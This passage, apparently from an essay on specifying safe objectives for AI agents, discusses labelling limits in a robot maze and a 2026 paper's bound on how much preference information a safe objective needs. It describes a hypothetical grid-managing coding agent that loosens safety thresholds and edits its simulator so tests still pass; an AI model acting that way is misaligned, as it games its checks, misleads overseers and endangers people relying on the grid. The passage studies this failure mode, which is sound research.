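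This reply works well for missing labels but less well for the maze. A designer might add a label for "the second robot can still reach its corner". On the map this is always true, because the first robot could step aside at any moment. But under its strategy the first robot never steps aside, and a label for a state or transition can't show that. Requiring the first robot to leave the corner free infinitely often comes closer, but it could leave the corner free for only one step at a time, too briefly for the second robot to get there. Better labels for the environment also can't distinguish two robots with the same policy.

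A designer may also never be able to finish the model. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer can forbid both changes once somebody has thought of them. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can typically patch any particular failure, but argue that there are too many to list in advance.

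They support this with a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain. The agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy, which scores outcomes. A formula about finite traces can serve as such a proxy, with a score of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The number of bits must be at least

D / α,

where α is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures the gap between the value that counts as safe and roughly the value an agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. If these values are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With α equal to one in a million, a safe objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. A formula of 100 ordinary characters has at most 800 bits.

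The theorem assumes that the designer's preferences about outcomes are independent, so knowing that one delivery is good gives no information about an almost identical one. Formulas are short because preferences usually aren't independent. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes with equal value, and α then becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. If all clean coffee deliveries form one group that a capable robot can almost always reach, α is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits.

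Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping helps much in realistic cases. Their calculation assumes a deterministic environment in which either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. That assumption seems too strong for the coffee task, where one blocked route to the office usually leaves others open. The bound is more worrying for the grid if its designer can't describe the acceptable outcomes in a few broad groups.

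One remedy they suggest is to keep correcting the proxy while the agent operates. The coffee robot's designer could add the proposition x after the first spill, but the grid's designer would have to notice the edited simulator before it led to a blackout.
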